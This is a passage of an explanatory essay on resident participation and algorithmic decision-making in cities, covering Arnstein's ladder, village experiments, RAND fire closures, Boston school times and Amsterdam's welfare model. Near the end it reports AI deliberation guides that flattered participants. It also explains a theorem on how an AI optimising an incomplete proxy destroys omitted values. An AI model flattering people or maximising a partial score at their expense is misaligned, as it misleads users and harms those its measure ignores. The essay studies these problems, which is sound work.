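| 7. Delegated power | Outvote officials on a plan | New Haven, where one neighbourhood's residents held 11 of 21 seats |
| 6. Partnership | Bargain with officials on agreed terms | Philadelphia, where residents held 5 of 11 seats |
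| 5. Placation | Advise, while officials decide | Most Model Cities committees |
| 4. Consultation | Give their opinions | Surveys and public hearings |
| 3. Informing | Hear about the plan | Pamphlets and posters |
| 2. Therapy | Attend sessions meant to improve them | Clean-up campaigns for public housing tenants |
| 1. Manipulation | Lend their names | Urban renewal's advisory committees |

Her test was whether residents had enough power to make officials act on their views. Residents can speak at a hearing, and officials may listen, but nothing obliges the officials to act. Participation first passes this test at the sixth rung.

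Arnstein's examples show why she was so strict. In Providence, elected residents of a neighbourhood that was half Black and half white spent an hour discussing where to put six playgrounds for small children. Several Black representatives pointed out that the city had proposed four for the white district and only two for theirs. An official replied with a long technical explanation of land costs. Most of the residents did not understand it, and the group endorsed the plan. Federal observers could see fairer options within the same budget.

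Surveys could mislead too. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds most, but most of the women did not know what else they could have asked for. Arnstein thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was possible. An AI system that asked the same question would get the same misleading answer unless it also explained the options.

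Only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities shared significant power with residents, and all but one of these did so only under pressure from angry residents. In Philadelphia, officials called a hurried meeting and asked community leaders to endorse an application of more than 400 pages. The leaders threatened a protest and got a couple of weeks to read it. They then wrote their own section on participation, which the city included word for word. The residents' council eventually received more than $20,000 a month, which paid for its own planners and organisers, much as Davidoff had wanted. The city also had to settle any differences with the residents before it could send a plan to the city council.

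A later case in Boston went further. In 1988 the Boston Redevelopment Authority let the Dudley Street Neighborhood Initiative, a resident-led group in Roxbury, use eminent domain to acquire vacant lots. The same authority had taken the West End thirty years earlier. The group put the land into a trust for affordable housing. It is encouraging that residents used the power that had once cleared districts like theirs. But the lots were empty, so the group did not have to decide whose homes to demolish. One neighbourhood also can't show how others would use the same power.

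A higher rung on Arnstein's ladder does not guarantee a better result, and one of her own examples is of a low rung that produced a good one. Planners in Denver assumed that residents needed consumer education, because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents explained that the shopkeepers also gave credit and advice, and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. The planners agreed to set up sources of credit instead. The residents were only consulted, but this worked because the planners were willing to change their minds.

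Arnstein took seriously the arguments that full community control might cost more, let local opportunists take over, or put residents in charge of a programme without enough money to succeed. She did not compare outcomes across neighbourhoods on different rungs, so her ladder is a good way to tell who has power but not whether sharing it leads to better housing.

### Two experiments

Places that involve their residents may differ from other places in ways that affect the results, just as cities that sought more renewal money did.

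Participatory budgeting, which began in the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre in 1989, lets residents discuss and vote on part of a city's budget. The economist Sónia Gonçalves found that Brazilian cities that adopted it spent more on health and sanitation and had lower infant mortality, and the political scientists Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler found similar results. The link is plausible, since clean water and sewers save infants' lives. But the cities chose to adopt the system, and a mayor who wanted it may also have wanted to spend more on poor districts, and might have done so without it. Following the same cities over time helps account for differences between them that stay constant, but it doesn't separate the effect of participatory budgeting from the effects of other policies that a new mayor introduces at the same time.

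Choosing at random which places hold a vote avoids this. Olken (2010), in *Direct Democracy and Local Public Goods*, did so in 49 Indonesian villages that were applying for small public works. Each village proposed two projects, one from the village as a whole and one from its women. In 32 villages, representatives chose the projects at meetings, as usual. In the other 17, all adults could vote on the general project and all women on the women's project. The villages averaged 2,200 inhabitants, but a typical meeting drew only about 48 people, most of them officials, neighbourhood heads or representatives of local groups. The votes drew an average of 807 people, or 79% of those eligible.

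In *Reshaping Institutions*, Casey, Glennerster and Miguel (2012) tested community-driven development in Sierra Leone. In this approach, a donor gives a village money and helps its residents decide together how to spend it. They chose 118 of 236 villages at random to take part in a programme called GoBifo, or "Move Forward". Each received about $4,700, roughly $100 per household. A facilitator visited each village about once a week, for a total of about six months over three and a half years. Women and adults under 35 had to have leading roles, and one of the three signatories to the village bank account had to be a woman.

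The Indonesian experiment compares two ways of making the same decision. GoBifo villages, by contrast, got both money and help with participation, while the comparison villages got neither. If a GoBifo village has a better school, the grant alone may explain it.

### What gets built, and who benefits

In Indonesia, giving everyone a vote barely changed the kind of general project villages chose. Roads and bridges made up 59% of projects chosen by vote and 61% of those chosen at meetings. The women's votes seemed to favour roads and water supplies over irrigation, but with so few villages the difference could easily be due to chance.

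Villagers cared more about where a project went than what type it was. Almost everyone Olken interviewed preferred a second-best project in their own hamlet, one of the clusters of houses that make up a village, to their favourite project too far away to use. When all women could vote, the women's project was more likely to go to a poorer hamlet. But there is weaker evidence that the type of project moved closer to what village leaders preferred.

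Olken's explanation is that voting changed only the final choice. Each hamlet still drew up its own proposal beforehand, and leaders may have dominated that stage in the poorer hamlets. A poor woman could then vote for a project near her home, but it might be a road when she would have preferred a well.

Arnstein described a cruder version of this in New Haven. Residents had not helped to write the plan, but officials asked 300 of them to raise their hands for or against each part of it, such as a health clinic. An observer compared this to asking who was in favour of motherhood.

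Leaders could also make deals to influence a vote. One Indonesian village head had planned to steer the project to a hamlet whose support he needed at the next election. When he learned that everyone would vote, he persuaded another hamlet to back his choice by promising to lobby later for a road for that hamlet. Deals like this might explain why the general projects changed so little, although Olken found no systematic evidence of them.

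Andrew Beath, Fotini Christia and Ruben Enikolopov made a similar comparison in 250 Afghan villages. They found that local elites influenced the choice of projects at consultation meetings but not in secret ballots. A vote can therefore change what gets built, at least where elites would otherwise influence the choice.

The GoBifo villages ended up with more and better public facilities, such as schools and latrines, than the comparison villages. They also had more market activity, and their households owned more. Across 39 measures of the programme's delivery, public works and economic welfare, the average gain was 0.3 standard deviations, where one standard deviation measures how much the comparison villages differed among themselves. The benefits were spread fairly evenly within villages. Little money seems to have gone missing, as villagers confirmed 86.5% of the 273 payments the researchers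 checked and the programme had signed vouchers for the rest.

Casey (2018), in *Radical Decentralization*, reviewed trials of seven such programmes, including those in Indonesia, Sierra Leone and Afghanistan. The Afghan programme, the National Solidarity Program, funded about 90,000 projects in 35,000 communities. Casey concluded that these programmes deliver public works and modest economic gains at low cost, even in very difficult places.

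These results are only a rough guide for an American or European city. The programmes mostly operated in poor rural areas where the state had built very little, and villagers were choosing among projects that would help them, such as a well or a road. A process that works well for those choices could fail when the decision is whether to demolish some of the participants' homes.

### Satisfaction with the decision

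Voting had a much larger effect on what Indonesian villagers thought of the decision. The share who said the chosen project matched their wishes rose by 21 percentage points, the share who expected to benefit from it by 18, and overall satisfaction with the programme by 13.

At least two-thirds of the effect on each measure of satisfaction remained after Olken adjusted for the type of project, its location and whether it was the one the villager had most wanted, so most of the effect probably didn't come from people liking the new projects better. Men, who had no vote on the women's project, were no more satisfied with it in the villages that voted. Voting also didn't change what people thought of the village head or Indonesia's president, so it hadn't just made them happier with government in general.

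This is a good result for those who think people deserve a say for its own sake. It may have practical benefits too, since 84% of people in the voting villages said they would help with the building work, compared with 70% in the other villages. But Olken asked these questions before any building began, so villagers were reporting what they expected and intended. The programme later funded only 23 of the 98 projects.

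A city should also be careful about using satisfaction as a proxy for good results. If a vote can make people happier with much the same project, a rise in satisfaction does not show that they got more of what they needed. The Indonesian votes did determine which project the village proposed, but an agency that cared only about its approval ratings might try to raise them by holding a vote that had no influence on the project.

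### Who holds power afterwards

GoBifo's designers wanted it to provide things like schools and latrines, but they also expected women and young adults who had helped run a project to speak up when their village made other decisions. Before the programme, 59% of men who attended a community meeting in the comparison villages had spoken at it, compared with 29% of women.

People may tell an interviewer what the programme taught them to say, so Casey and her colleagues also watched what villages did. As the programme was ending, they gave every village, including those outside it, three things:

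1. Six vouchers for building materials, each worth about $17 if the village raised about $33 of its own. Using them took cooperation, since few people had savings.
2. A choice between batteries and salt as a gift. Observers sat outside the circle and recorded who spoke.
3. A plastic tarpaulin. The researchers came back five months later to find out who had used it.

The GoBifo villages did not raise more money for the vouchers, and women there were no more likely to attend or speak at meetings. Chiefs had as much control over the new village committees as over similar bodies elsewhere. Nearly every village, with or without the programme, shared the tarpaulin, perhaps because the researchers had handed it over in front of everyone. Across 155 measures of local institutions and attitudes, the average change was 0.03 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero.

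With so many measures, a few were bound to look impressive by chance, so the researchers had written down their hypotheses and measures before they analysed the results. The result for one of the 12 hypotheses, that GoBifo increased participation in local government, would have been statistically significant on its own, but was not once they adjusted for testing the other 11. They wrote that without the plan, they could have presented two opposite and wrong accounts of the programme's effect on institutions.

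Later evidence is a little more favourable. Other economists reanalysed the data with more sensitive methods and found some early gains in institutions. *Long-Run Effects of Aid* (Casey, Glennerster and colleagues, 2023) covers a follow-up in all 236 villages in 2016, 11 years after the programme began. The gain in public works and economic activity was still about two-thirds of its earlier size. Institutions had improved by 0.06 standard deviations, a very small gain but unlikely to be due to chance. About half the GoBifo villages had also received further grants after 2009, so the original project does not account for all of the gains.

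GoBifo's effect may have been weak because it never challenged the chiefs. Casey and colleagues contrast it with India, where the law reserves some village council seats for women. Those councils control substantial budgets, and research has found that reserving seats shifts spending towards what women want. This fits Arnstein's view that giving people power matters more than including them in a process. The comparison is only suggestive, since India and Sierra Leone differ in many other ways.

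### Who turns up, and who cannot

Meetings give power to the people who attend them. In Indonesia, roughly 20 times as many people voted as attended meetings, partly because voting took about 10 minutes and a meeting took about three hours. In the Model Cities neighbourhoods, HUD's staff found that the residents who took part came mostly from the upwardly mobile working class. The unemployed, the young and the poorest had less say, even though the programme was largely for them.

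Casey describes participation as a tax on people's time, and a regressive one when a rule requires the poorest to take part. One woman quoted by Arnstein complained that the surveyor got $3 an hour while her own washing didn't get done. Philadelphia's residents' council addressed this by paying its leaders $7 a meeting. Organising participation also takes money. GoBifo spent 63 cents on training and organising for every dollar it gave out in grants, which is hard to justify if the main lasting benefit is the latrine.

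Planning meetings in rich places attract an unrepresentative group too. The political scientists Katherine Levine Einstein, Maxwell Palmer and David Glick took the names of people who had spoken about proposed housing from the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in Massachusetts, and matched them to voter records. The speakers were older than other voters and more likely to be men and homeowners, and most of them opposed the new homes. We can't tell from the minutes how often a board turned down a project because of what it heard, but a board that assumed the speakers represented the town would badly misjudge what its residents wanted.

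Better attendance would fix only part of this. Many people who would live in a new block of flats do not live in the town yet, so they cannot vote there and have little reason to attend meetings. A town-wide vote might bring in more tenants, but it would still exclude people who have yet to move there. Critics argue that local control therefore blocks housing, which keeps rents high for everyone looking for a home.

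This is a serious objection to giving neighbourhoods the final say on new homes. It is weaker against giving residents a say in clearance, because the people with the most to lose from demolition already live there. Even so, Boston's officials could have claimed to be acting for future residents when they cleared the West End, and the people who moved into the towers did gain. A larger body, such as a regional government, could consider people outside the neighbourhood, but it could also more easily outvote the few thousand people whose homes would be demolished.

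## What happened when cities relied on computer models and algorithms?

City planners began to use computers while urban renewal was still under way. Computer models could in principle predict what would happen if a city cleared a district, whereas blight scores described only its current condition. Cities later used models and algorithms to decide which fire companies to close, when schools should start and which welfare applicants to investigate. Each time, somebody had to choose what the computer should predict or improve, and often other people noticed what that choice had left out.

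### San Francisco's renewal model

In the 1960s the federal government sponsored Community Renewal Programs, which considered the renewal needs of a whole city instead of one project at a time. San Francisco's City Planning Commission hired the consulting firm Arthur D. Little for its program. One volume of the firm's data summaries, *Data abstracts, San Francisco community renewal program* (1963), is 393 pages long.

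*Simulating renewal*, a history of the project, explains that the programme included a computer model meant to forecast how redevelopment would affect the housing market. Other cities badly needed such forecasts. In Boston's West End, for example, far fewer displaced families moved into public housing than officials had expected to qualify for it.

In *A Simulation Model for Renewal Programming*, the modellers described how they simulated changes in the condition of San Francisco's housing and in who would live there, given the decisions of private owners and households and the effects of public policy. A planner could compare forecasts with and without a clearance project. The model left out transport, perhaps because the city covers such a small area.

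The model did not work as a planning tool. In a 1973 book, Garry Brewer assessed it and a similar model for Pittsburgh on practical, technical, theoretical and ethical grounds. DeLeon (1973), in *Problems in Urban Modeling*, found Brewer's criticisms incisive and recommended the book especially to the politicians, bureaucrats and consultant it discussed. Other experts at the time thought that cities could be modelled and managed in this way once the technology was good enough. The planners and their consultants had chosen what to forecast, and they found the faults when they tried to use the results. The failure was expensive and disappointing, but it did less harm than if everybody had trusted a wrong forecast.

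The planner Douglass Lee was much more pessimistic in *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), which listed seven "sins" of the period's big urban models. The models were meant to copy a whole city and serve many purposes at once, but their results were too coarse to help with a particular decision. They were expensive and needed enormous amounts of data. Their equations often did not behave as the builders claimed, their many parts interacted in ways that were hard to follow, and the computing added errors. Lee advised planners to start with a specific problem and build only very simple models.

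Britton Harris, a planning professor who had long championed urban models, replied to Lee in *The Real Issues Concerning Lee's "Requiem"* (1994). He argued that planners have to predict what their plans will do, and that a city is too complicated for intuition alone. This is a good argument against giving up on models, but Lee had asked for simpler ones. An official's hunch about where displaced families will go is also a model, and nobody else can check it, though a model with thousands of inputs can be almost as hard to check.

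### Travel time and the New York fires

New York's fire department turned to modelling because it could not keep up with its calls. Alarms doubled between 1964 and 1970. In 1968 the city brought in the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, to help the department use its limited resources better. At eight o'clock on a summer evening, about half of the Bronx's fire companies (crews with their own engine or ladder truck) were typically already busy, according to a RAND report quoted in *"The Fires..." by Joe Flood*, Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe's rebuttal of Flood's book about the period.

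The department wanted to save lives and property, but it is hard to estimate how one more fire company will affect deaths, which are rare and depend on many other things. The analysts therefore relied heavily on the time a company takes to reach a fire, which they knew was a proxy. Carter and Ignall (1970), in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations*, discussed using the department's internal measures in place of wider ones, and how to handle loss of life and other rare but important events.

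Two of the RAND analysts, Peter Kolesar and Edward Blum, found that the average distance to a fire follows a simple rule:

average distance = k × √(area ÷ companies free to respond)

The constant k depends on the street layout and where the stations are. The square root comes from geometry. If each company has to cover four square miles instead of one, the typical trip is only twice as long.

RAND's *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Company Travel Times* (1974) also took account of how busy the companies were. The average number free is the number stationed in the area minus the number out on calls:

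companies free = companies stationed − (alarms per hour × company-hours spent on each alarm)

The analysts then converted distance into travel time, taking into account that a fire engine is slower on short trips because it has to speed up and slow down.

The rule can make closures seem less harmful than they are. If all 12 companies in a district are free and the city closes two, the average distance rises by only about 10%. But if six of the 12 are out on calls, the same closure cuts the number free from six to four, and the distance rises by 22%. A planner who used the average number of alarms over a whole day would underestimate the increase on a summer evening, when the most fires were burning.

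*Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* describes how the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others in November 1972. In areas with many fires, the city also began sending fewer companies in the initial response to alarms that were likely to be minor. According to the project's own account, these changes saved over $5 million a year, reduced the companies' workload and distributed the companies more fairly.

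RAND's *Fire Severity and Response Distance* (1977), a large test of the proxy, came out only after these closures. It used records of 115,000 building fires from 1968 to 1970 and counted a fire as serious if it destroyed more than 15% of the building's contents. In nine out of ten cases examined, a larger share of fires were serious on arrival when the first company had to travel further. In wood-frame and other non-fireproof buildings, the share typically rose by about 5 percent for each extra mile. Travel distance was therefore reasonable to measure, but the test covered only the first company to arrive, not how many others followed or how tired the crews were.

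The epidemiologists Deborah and Rodrick Wallace got hold of the RAND reports in 1973, and by 1978 had concluded that the cuts RAND recommended had set off an epidemic of building fires. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage* (Wallace and Wallace, 2017), an excerpt from their 1998 book, describes fire as a contagious disease of housing. Fires spread through poor neighbourhoods, and landlords nearby abandoned their buildings, which destroyed still more homes.

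Their case draws on the fire service's own statements. In 1968 the firefighters' unions used a dispute over workload to force the city to open 16 companies in poor neighbourhoods. Most were "second sections", extra companies that shared an overstretched company's work. In 1970 the South Bronx division chief, Charles Kirby, wrote that the new companies would handle much of the expected rise in fires and give the city time to deal with the causes. The city later closed or moved most of the second sections.

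The Wallaces also think some officials wanted poor neighbourhoods to shrink. The city's 1969 master plan predicted that residents would leave two-thirds to three-quarters of the homes in one part of the South Bronx within five years, and called this an opportunity for industrial renewal. The plan is evidence of what planners wanted to do with the land, but it doesn't show that the fire department chose its closures for this reason.

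In *The Fires* (2010), Joe Flood put more of the blame on the fire chief, John O'Hagan. He argued that O'Hagan used faulty RAND studies to close fire companies in poor neighbourhoods that lacked the political power to resist, partly to please politicians and the property industry.

O'Hagan Wolfe, who knew the chief, disputes almost all of this. She argues that RAND supplied tools but was not present when the department made its decisions, and that Flood cites no internal memo showing how it made them. Of the 12 second-section companies that Flood emphasises, she counts seven that the city closed and five that it reused nearby, all but one of those within three-quarters of a mile. She also points out that people had been leaving the Bronx since the 1950s. Civilian fire deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department had the most firefighters, and fell to 245 in 1975, when it had far fewer.

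O'Hagan Wolfe corrected Flood's claim that a census tract in the Soundview area had 836 buildings in 1970 and only nine in 1980. She found that 836 was the census count of homes, not buildings, and that the count had risen to 1,009 by 1980. Flood also named tract 173 as the worst-hit in the Bronx. The number of homes rose there too, from 1,539 to 2,004, but the number in buildings from before 1959 fell from 1,523 to 811. About half the older homes were therefore lost even though the total rose.

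Other parts of the rebuttal are weaker. O'Hagan Wolfe notes that the Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977, but the city was still adding companies in the late 1960s, so a net gain over the whole period doesn't show that the Bronx had enough in 1974. The fall in deaths isn't conclusive either, because a fire can destroy a family's home without killing anyone.

The city closed fire companies during a wave of terrible fires, but people dispute how many of the fires would have happened anyway. The closures were in places that already had many fires, so a before-and-after comparison could make the closures appear to have caused a rise that began earlier. A better test would compare neighbourhoods that lost companies with others that had similar fires, housing and poverty but kept theirs. Without such a test, the claim that the cuts burned down the Bronx is plausible but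 unproven.

City officials had decided to cut spending, and the analysts had chosen travel time to measure the harm the cuts would do. Opposition came from outside, through the unions, court cases in 1972 and 1974, and two researchers who read the technical reports.

### Boston's school timetable

In Boston, by contrast, families could see how an algorithm would affect them as soon as the city published its results. Boston Public Schools had worked with MIT researchers to plan its bus routes, and Route Fifty's *How One City Saved $5 Million by Routing School Buses* (2019) describes the savings. The district then asked an MIT team to help reset school hours. Start times affect the cost of buses because a bus that has finished its run for one school can make another for a school that starts later.

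The district chose the objectives. It wanted high schools to start later, because research links early starts to worse results and poorer health among teenagers. It also wanted elementary schools to finish by 4 p.m. and buses to cost less. According to *5 questions about Boston's plan to change school start times, answered* (2017), officials promised to spend the savings from the new hours on classrooms but gave no figure for them.

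The School Committee approved the policy on December 6, 2017. It would have given 84% of the city's 125 schools new start times and raised the share of high-school students starting after 8 a.m. from 27% to over 94%. But the buses still had to serve the other schools in the morning. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) reported that the Henderson School, which had a three-year-old pupil, would have moved from 8:30 to 7:15.

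Parents of young children protested at public meetings and a Christmas tree lighting, according to Universal Hub's *BPS cancels start-time changes*. Some planned to protest at the mayor's inauguration on January 1. The district withdrew the new start times on December 22, only 16 days after the vote, according to Mission Hill Gazette's *BPS will not implement new start times after blowback from parents, community* (2018).

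Over 18 months of consultation, the district had held 17 meetings and reached about 10,000 students, relatives and staff. But according to The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019), officials had not made clear how the changes would affect families' schedules, and families had no chance to try out the model. A parent could support later mornings for teenagers without realising that this might mean a 7:15 start for a three-year-old.

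Withdrawing the plan after the parents' protest spared young children very early mornings, but it also kept the old timetable, with late starts for some students and early ones for others. The MIT researchers had found those hours inequitable. Most parents preferred a start between 8:00 and 8:30, and only 10% of white students had to start before 8:00. The district said it would develop a new schedule "grounded in equity".

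### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took much more care over fairness than most cities. Its caseworkers screened every welfare application and passed suspicious ones to investigators, who could demand bank records or visit people at home unannounced. More than half of these investigations found no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began to design Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. Officials wanted it to send fewer people for investigation while finding more of the applications with errors. They hoped to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

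They also knew how badly such a system could go wrong. With the help of an algorithm, the national government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Data scientists trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The team chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect. The model did not use gender or nationality, and the team tried to avoid facts that might reveal them indirectly.

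The city still had to decide what "fair" meant. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports tested the algorithm's first version against four definitions of fairness.

| What fairness would require to be equal | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
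| Share of flagged applicants who were flagged wrongly | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants who were flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants on three of these definitions, but unfair to Dutch applicants when judged by the share of flags that were wrong. Amsterdam chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

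No model could have satisfied all four definitions. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones were labelled as worth investigating. When groups differ like this, making one kind of error equal between them makes another unequal. The labels also came from earlier investigations, and the city admitted that they were partly subjective. If caseworkers had been too suspicious of migrants, the model could have learned the same bias.

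In tests on recent applications, the first version was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The team corrected for this by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among cases worth investigating, it gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western ones, and it did the reverse for cases with nothing to investigate. Western and non-Western applicants were then wrongly flagged at almost the same rate. But the correction made the model more unfair to full-time parents, and the city had not checked for this.

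The consulting firm Deloitte and the city's data protection bodies approved the project. The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 welfare recipients, advocates and others who advised the city, heard about the plan in late 2021 and asked the city to stop it in March 2022. Its members objected to variables such as age, and the team removed some of these. They also argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so processing everyone's personal data was disproportionate. Removing variables did not answer this second objection, which would have applied even to a perfectly fair model. Elected councillors had even less influence, since officials told them about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

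The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through Smart Check in 2023. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was hardly any better at finding applications that needed investigating. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

Lighthouse Reports argues convincingly that the cut-off of 0.56 was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the extra flags. More than half of the training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher cut-off could have prevented the extra flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

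The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. In it, the model seemed to do better than the old method and wrongly flagged fewer people, while the bias test was inconclusive. The newsroom's account is more persuasive because it is based on detailed results that the city calculated from its own records, though the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier figures. In both accounts, the city could not show that the model was free of discrimination.

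In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official for social affairs, stopped the Smart Check pilot, and the city council later agreed. The project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes claims from before the pilot that it is fairer and more accurate than staff.

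Amsterdam deserves credit for finding the problem early. Its officials had set the objective and chosen the definition of fairness, but they had also agreed in advance what results the pilot would need. They gave journalists the code and data to check it. The city then went back to using its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people, according to the city's own analysis. It promised a report on the caseworkers' biases but postponed it several times.

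Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought the city had picked the wrong goal. He asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a model would use much of the same data, and people it flagged wrongly would get an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

### AI systems that lay out neighbourhoods

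Researchers have also trained AI systems to design neighbourhoods. *Spatial planning of urban communities via deep reinforcement learning* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example. In reinforcement learning, a program tries many actions and learns which ones earn the highest reward. Their program represented a community as a network and chose land uses and roads one step at a time, with each choice affecting the next.

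Researchers used deep reinforcement learning to plan a "15-minute city", where people can reach most of their daily needs within 15 minutes on foot or by bicycle. They rewarded the model for services, ecology and traffic, according to the Network Intelligence Research Center's *How Deep Reinforcement Learning Shapes 15-Minute City Community Planning*. These aims reflect a much more generous idea of a good neighbourhood than Portland's blight score, which penalised low rents.

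According to the summary in *Research on the Spatial Data Intelligent Foundation Model* (2024), the program's plans scored higher than human designers' plans in both invented and real communities. Designers who worked with the program also produced better-scoring plans in less time. This was a technical achievement, but the scores measured the same kinds of things the researchers had rewarded during training. A human designer who placed a clinic slightly further away to keep a popular market would have lost points. The comparison shows that the program was better at raising the scores, which is only part of designing a good neighbourhood.

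Later researchers have kept the method and changed the reward. *RL-Driven Sustainable Land-Use Allocation for the Lake Malawi Basin* (2026) took an approach others had used to cut urban carbon emissions and applied it to the value of what forests, wetlands and other ecosystems provide. *Transit-Oriented Land Use Planning Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combined land use with public transport. The method's flexibility is convenient, but it also means the program gives no warning if the researchers have picked a bad goal.

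*Intelli-Planner* (2026) added a large language model, which recommends a use for each plot based on the planning goal and what is already there. Its developers tested it on communities in or near Beijing, Chicago and Madrid, each with 34 to 57 areas to plan. They gave every part of the reward the same weight. Even equal weights can decide which plan wins. Suppose one layout scores 0.9 for services and 0.4 for green space, and another scores 0.6 for both. With equal weights, the first wins 1.3 to 1.2, but if green space counts double, the second wins 1.8 to 1.7.

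Intelli-Planner also used a language model to play residents and rate the plans. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes an earlier system that went further, in which AI agents with different daily needs discussed how to allocate land. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (2025), a survey, covers another that simulates people's lives in a planned district, interviews the simulated residents and revises the plan. Simulating residents can catch obvious mistakes with little effort, such as a school that no child can reach. It is a poor substitute for asking real people, because a simulated West Ender would mention the grandmother next door only if the model already had some reason to include her.

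The researchers chose the objectives in all of these studies, and they mostly looked for errors with their own scores or simulations. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) involved real people, who considered a street plan with the help of two AI guides. One guide helped them understand the plan and the other helped them reflect on their own views. Eight participants (4%) said without being asked that the guides tended to agree with, flatter or reassure them too much. Most of these complaints were about the guide meant to help them reflect.

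## Why can a stronger optimiser make a partial measure more harmful?

The AI program that planned whole communities beat human designers on the scores its makers had chosen. When a score leaves out something people value, an agent that is good at raising the score can do more damage than a clumsy one, even if their intentions are equally good. A small example with invented numbers shows how this happens, and a theorem from AI research states when to expect it.

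### A city with 100 units to divide

Suppose a city has 100 units of land and money to divide between housing quality, q, and neighbourhood ties, t. Units for ties might go towards keeping relatives on the same street or leaving room for corner shops. Residents want both, and each extra unit of either is worth a little less to them than the one before. A simple formula with this property is:

true value = √q + √t, where q + t = 100

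The city's measure counts only q.

| Housing (q) | Ties (t) | City's measure | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 20 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 80 | 13.4 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 10.0 |

The city starts with 20 units in housing. As it moves towards 50, the measure and the true value rise together, so an official who compared them then would think the measure was reliable. Between 50 and 80, the city loses everything it had gained. After 80, residents are worse off than when the programme began, but the measure is still rising. The last unit does the most harm, because it adds 0.05 to the true value through better housing and takes away 1 through lost ties.

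An agency that ran out of money at 50 would have done some good, partly by luck. A more capable agency using the same measure could reach 100. This can happen without anyone cheating or wanting the wrong thing.

### What the theorem proves

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. It describes the world by a list of attributes that a person values. More of each is better, but limited resources make it impossible to have more of everything. The person gives a robot (the paper's word for any AI agent) a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes. The robot then changes the world step by step, within the resource limit, and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

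Their first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. As long as some of an omitted attribute is left, the robot can reduce it a little and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy includes. In the city example, ties fall to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this isn't necessarily bad, since the lowest level of some attributes may be tolerable.

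The main theorem gives conditions under which fully optimising a proxy is harmful. For any level of well-being, however low, a robot that fully optimises the proxy will leave the person below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true of any proxy that omits at least one attribute, whatever method the robot uses. The theorem requires the set of possible states that meet any given standard of well-being to be "compact", which roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to something impossible or undesirable. This requirement is also necessary, because without it one can construct an incomplete proxy that a robot could push to its limit while well-being keeps returning to an acceptable level.

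The city example illustrates the proof. Suppose the council rejects any plan with a true value below 13. Among the plans it would accept, the one with the most housing puts about 86 units into housing. Moving one more unit from ties to housing raises the score but makes the plan unacceptable to the council. An agent that reaches the highest score must therefore choose a plan the council would reject.

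The city example is milder than the theorem, because ties cannot fall below zero and the true value never drops below 10. The theorem allows for attributes that can get much worse. For example, neighbours can come to fear each other, which is worse than being strangers.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but reward only the first two. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls. In this example, the same happens whichever two attributes the designers reward.

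### When the result fails

The damage depends on the omitted good competing with the counted one. If improving homes took nothing away from neighbourhood ties, the city could put 100 units into housing while ties stayed at 80, and the true value would be 18.9. Repairing homes can come close to this, and so can rebuilding them on the same site, as Chile did for some of Santiago's slum families. But in the West End, the luxury towers and the old community needed the same land. A measure that ignored ties was therefore dangerous in a clearance programme, though it might have done little harm in a repair programme.

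The harm is also limited if something stops the omitted good from falling too low. Suppose a law reserves at least 40 units for ties. An agent that maximises only housing then stops at 60 units of housing, where the true value is about 14.1, better than at the start and almost the best possible. Legislators could set such a minimum without knowing exactly how much ties are worth, but they would need some way to notice when an agency had gone below it.

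The result also depends on diminishing value. If the true value were q + t, every division would be worth 100, and ignoring ties could not reduce the total. This might roughly describe two similar bus routes, but it poorly describes a family's last relative nearby.

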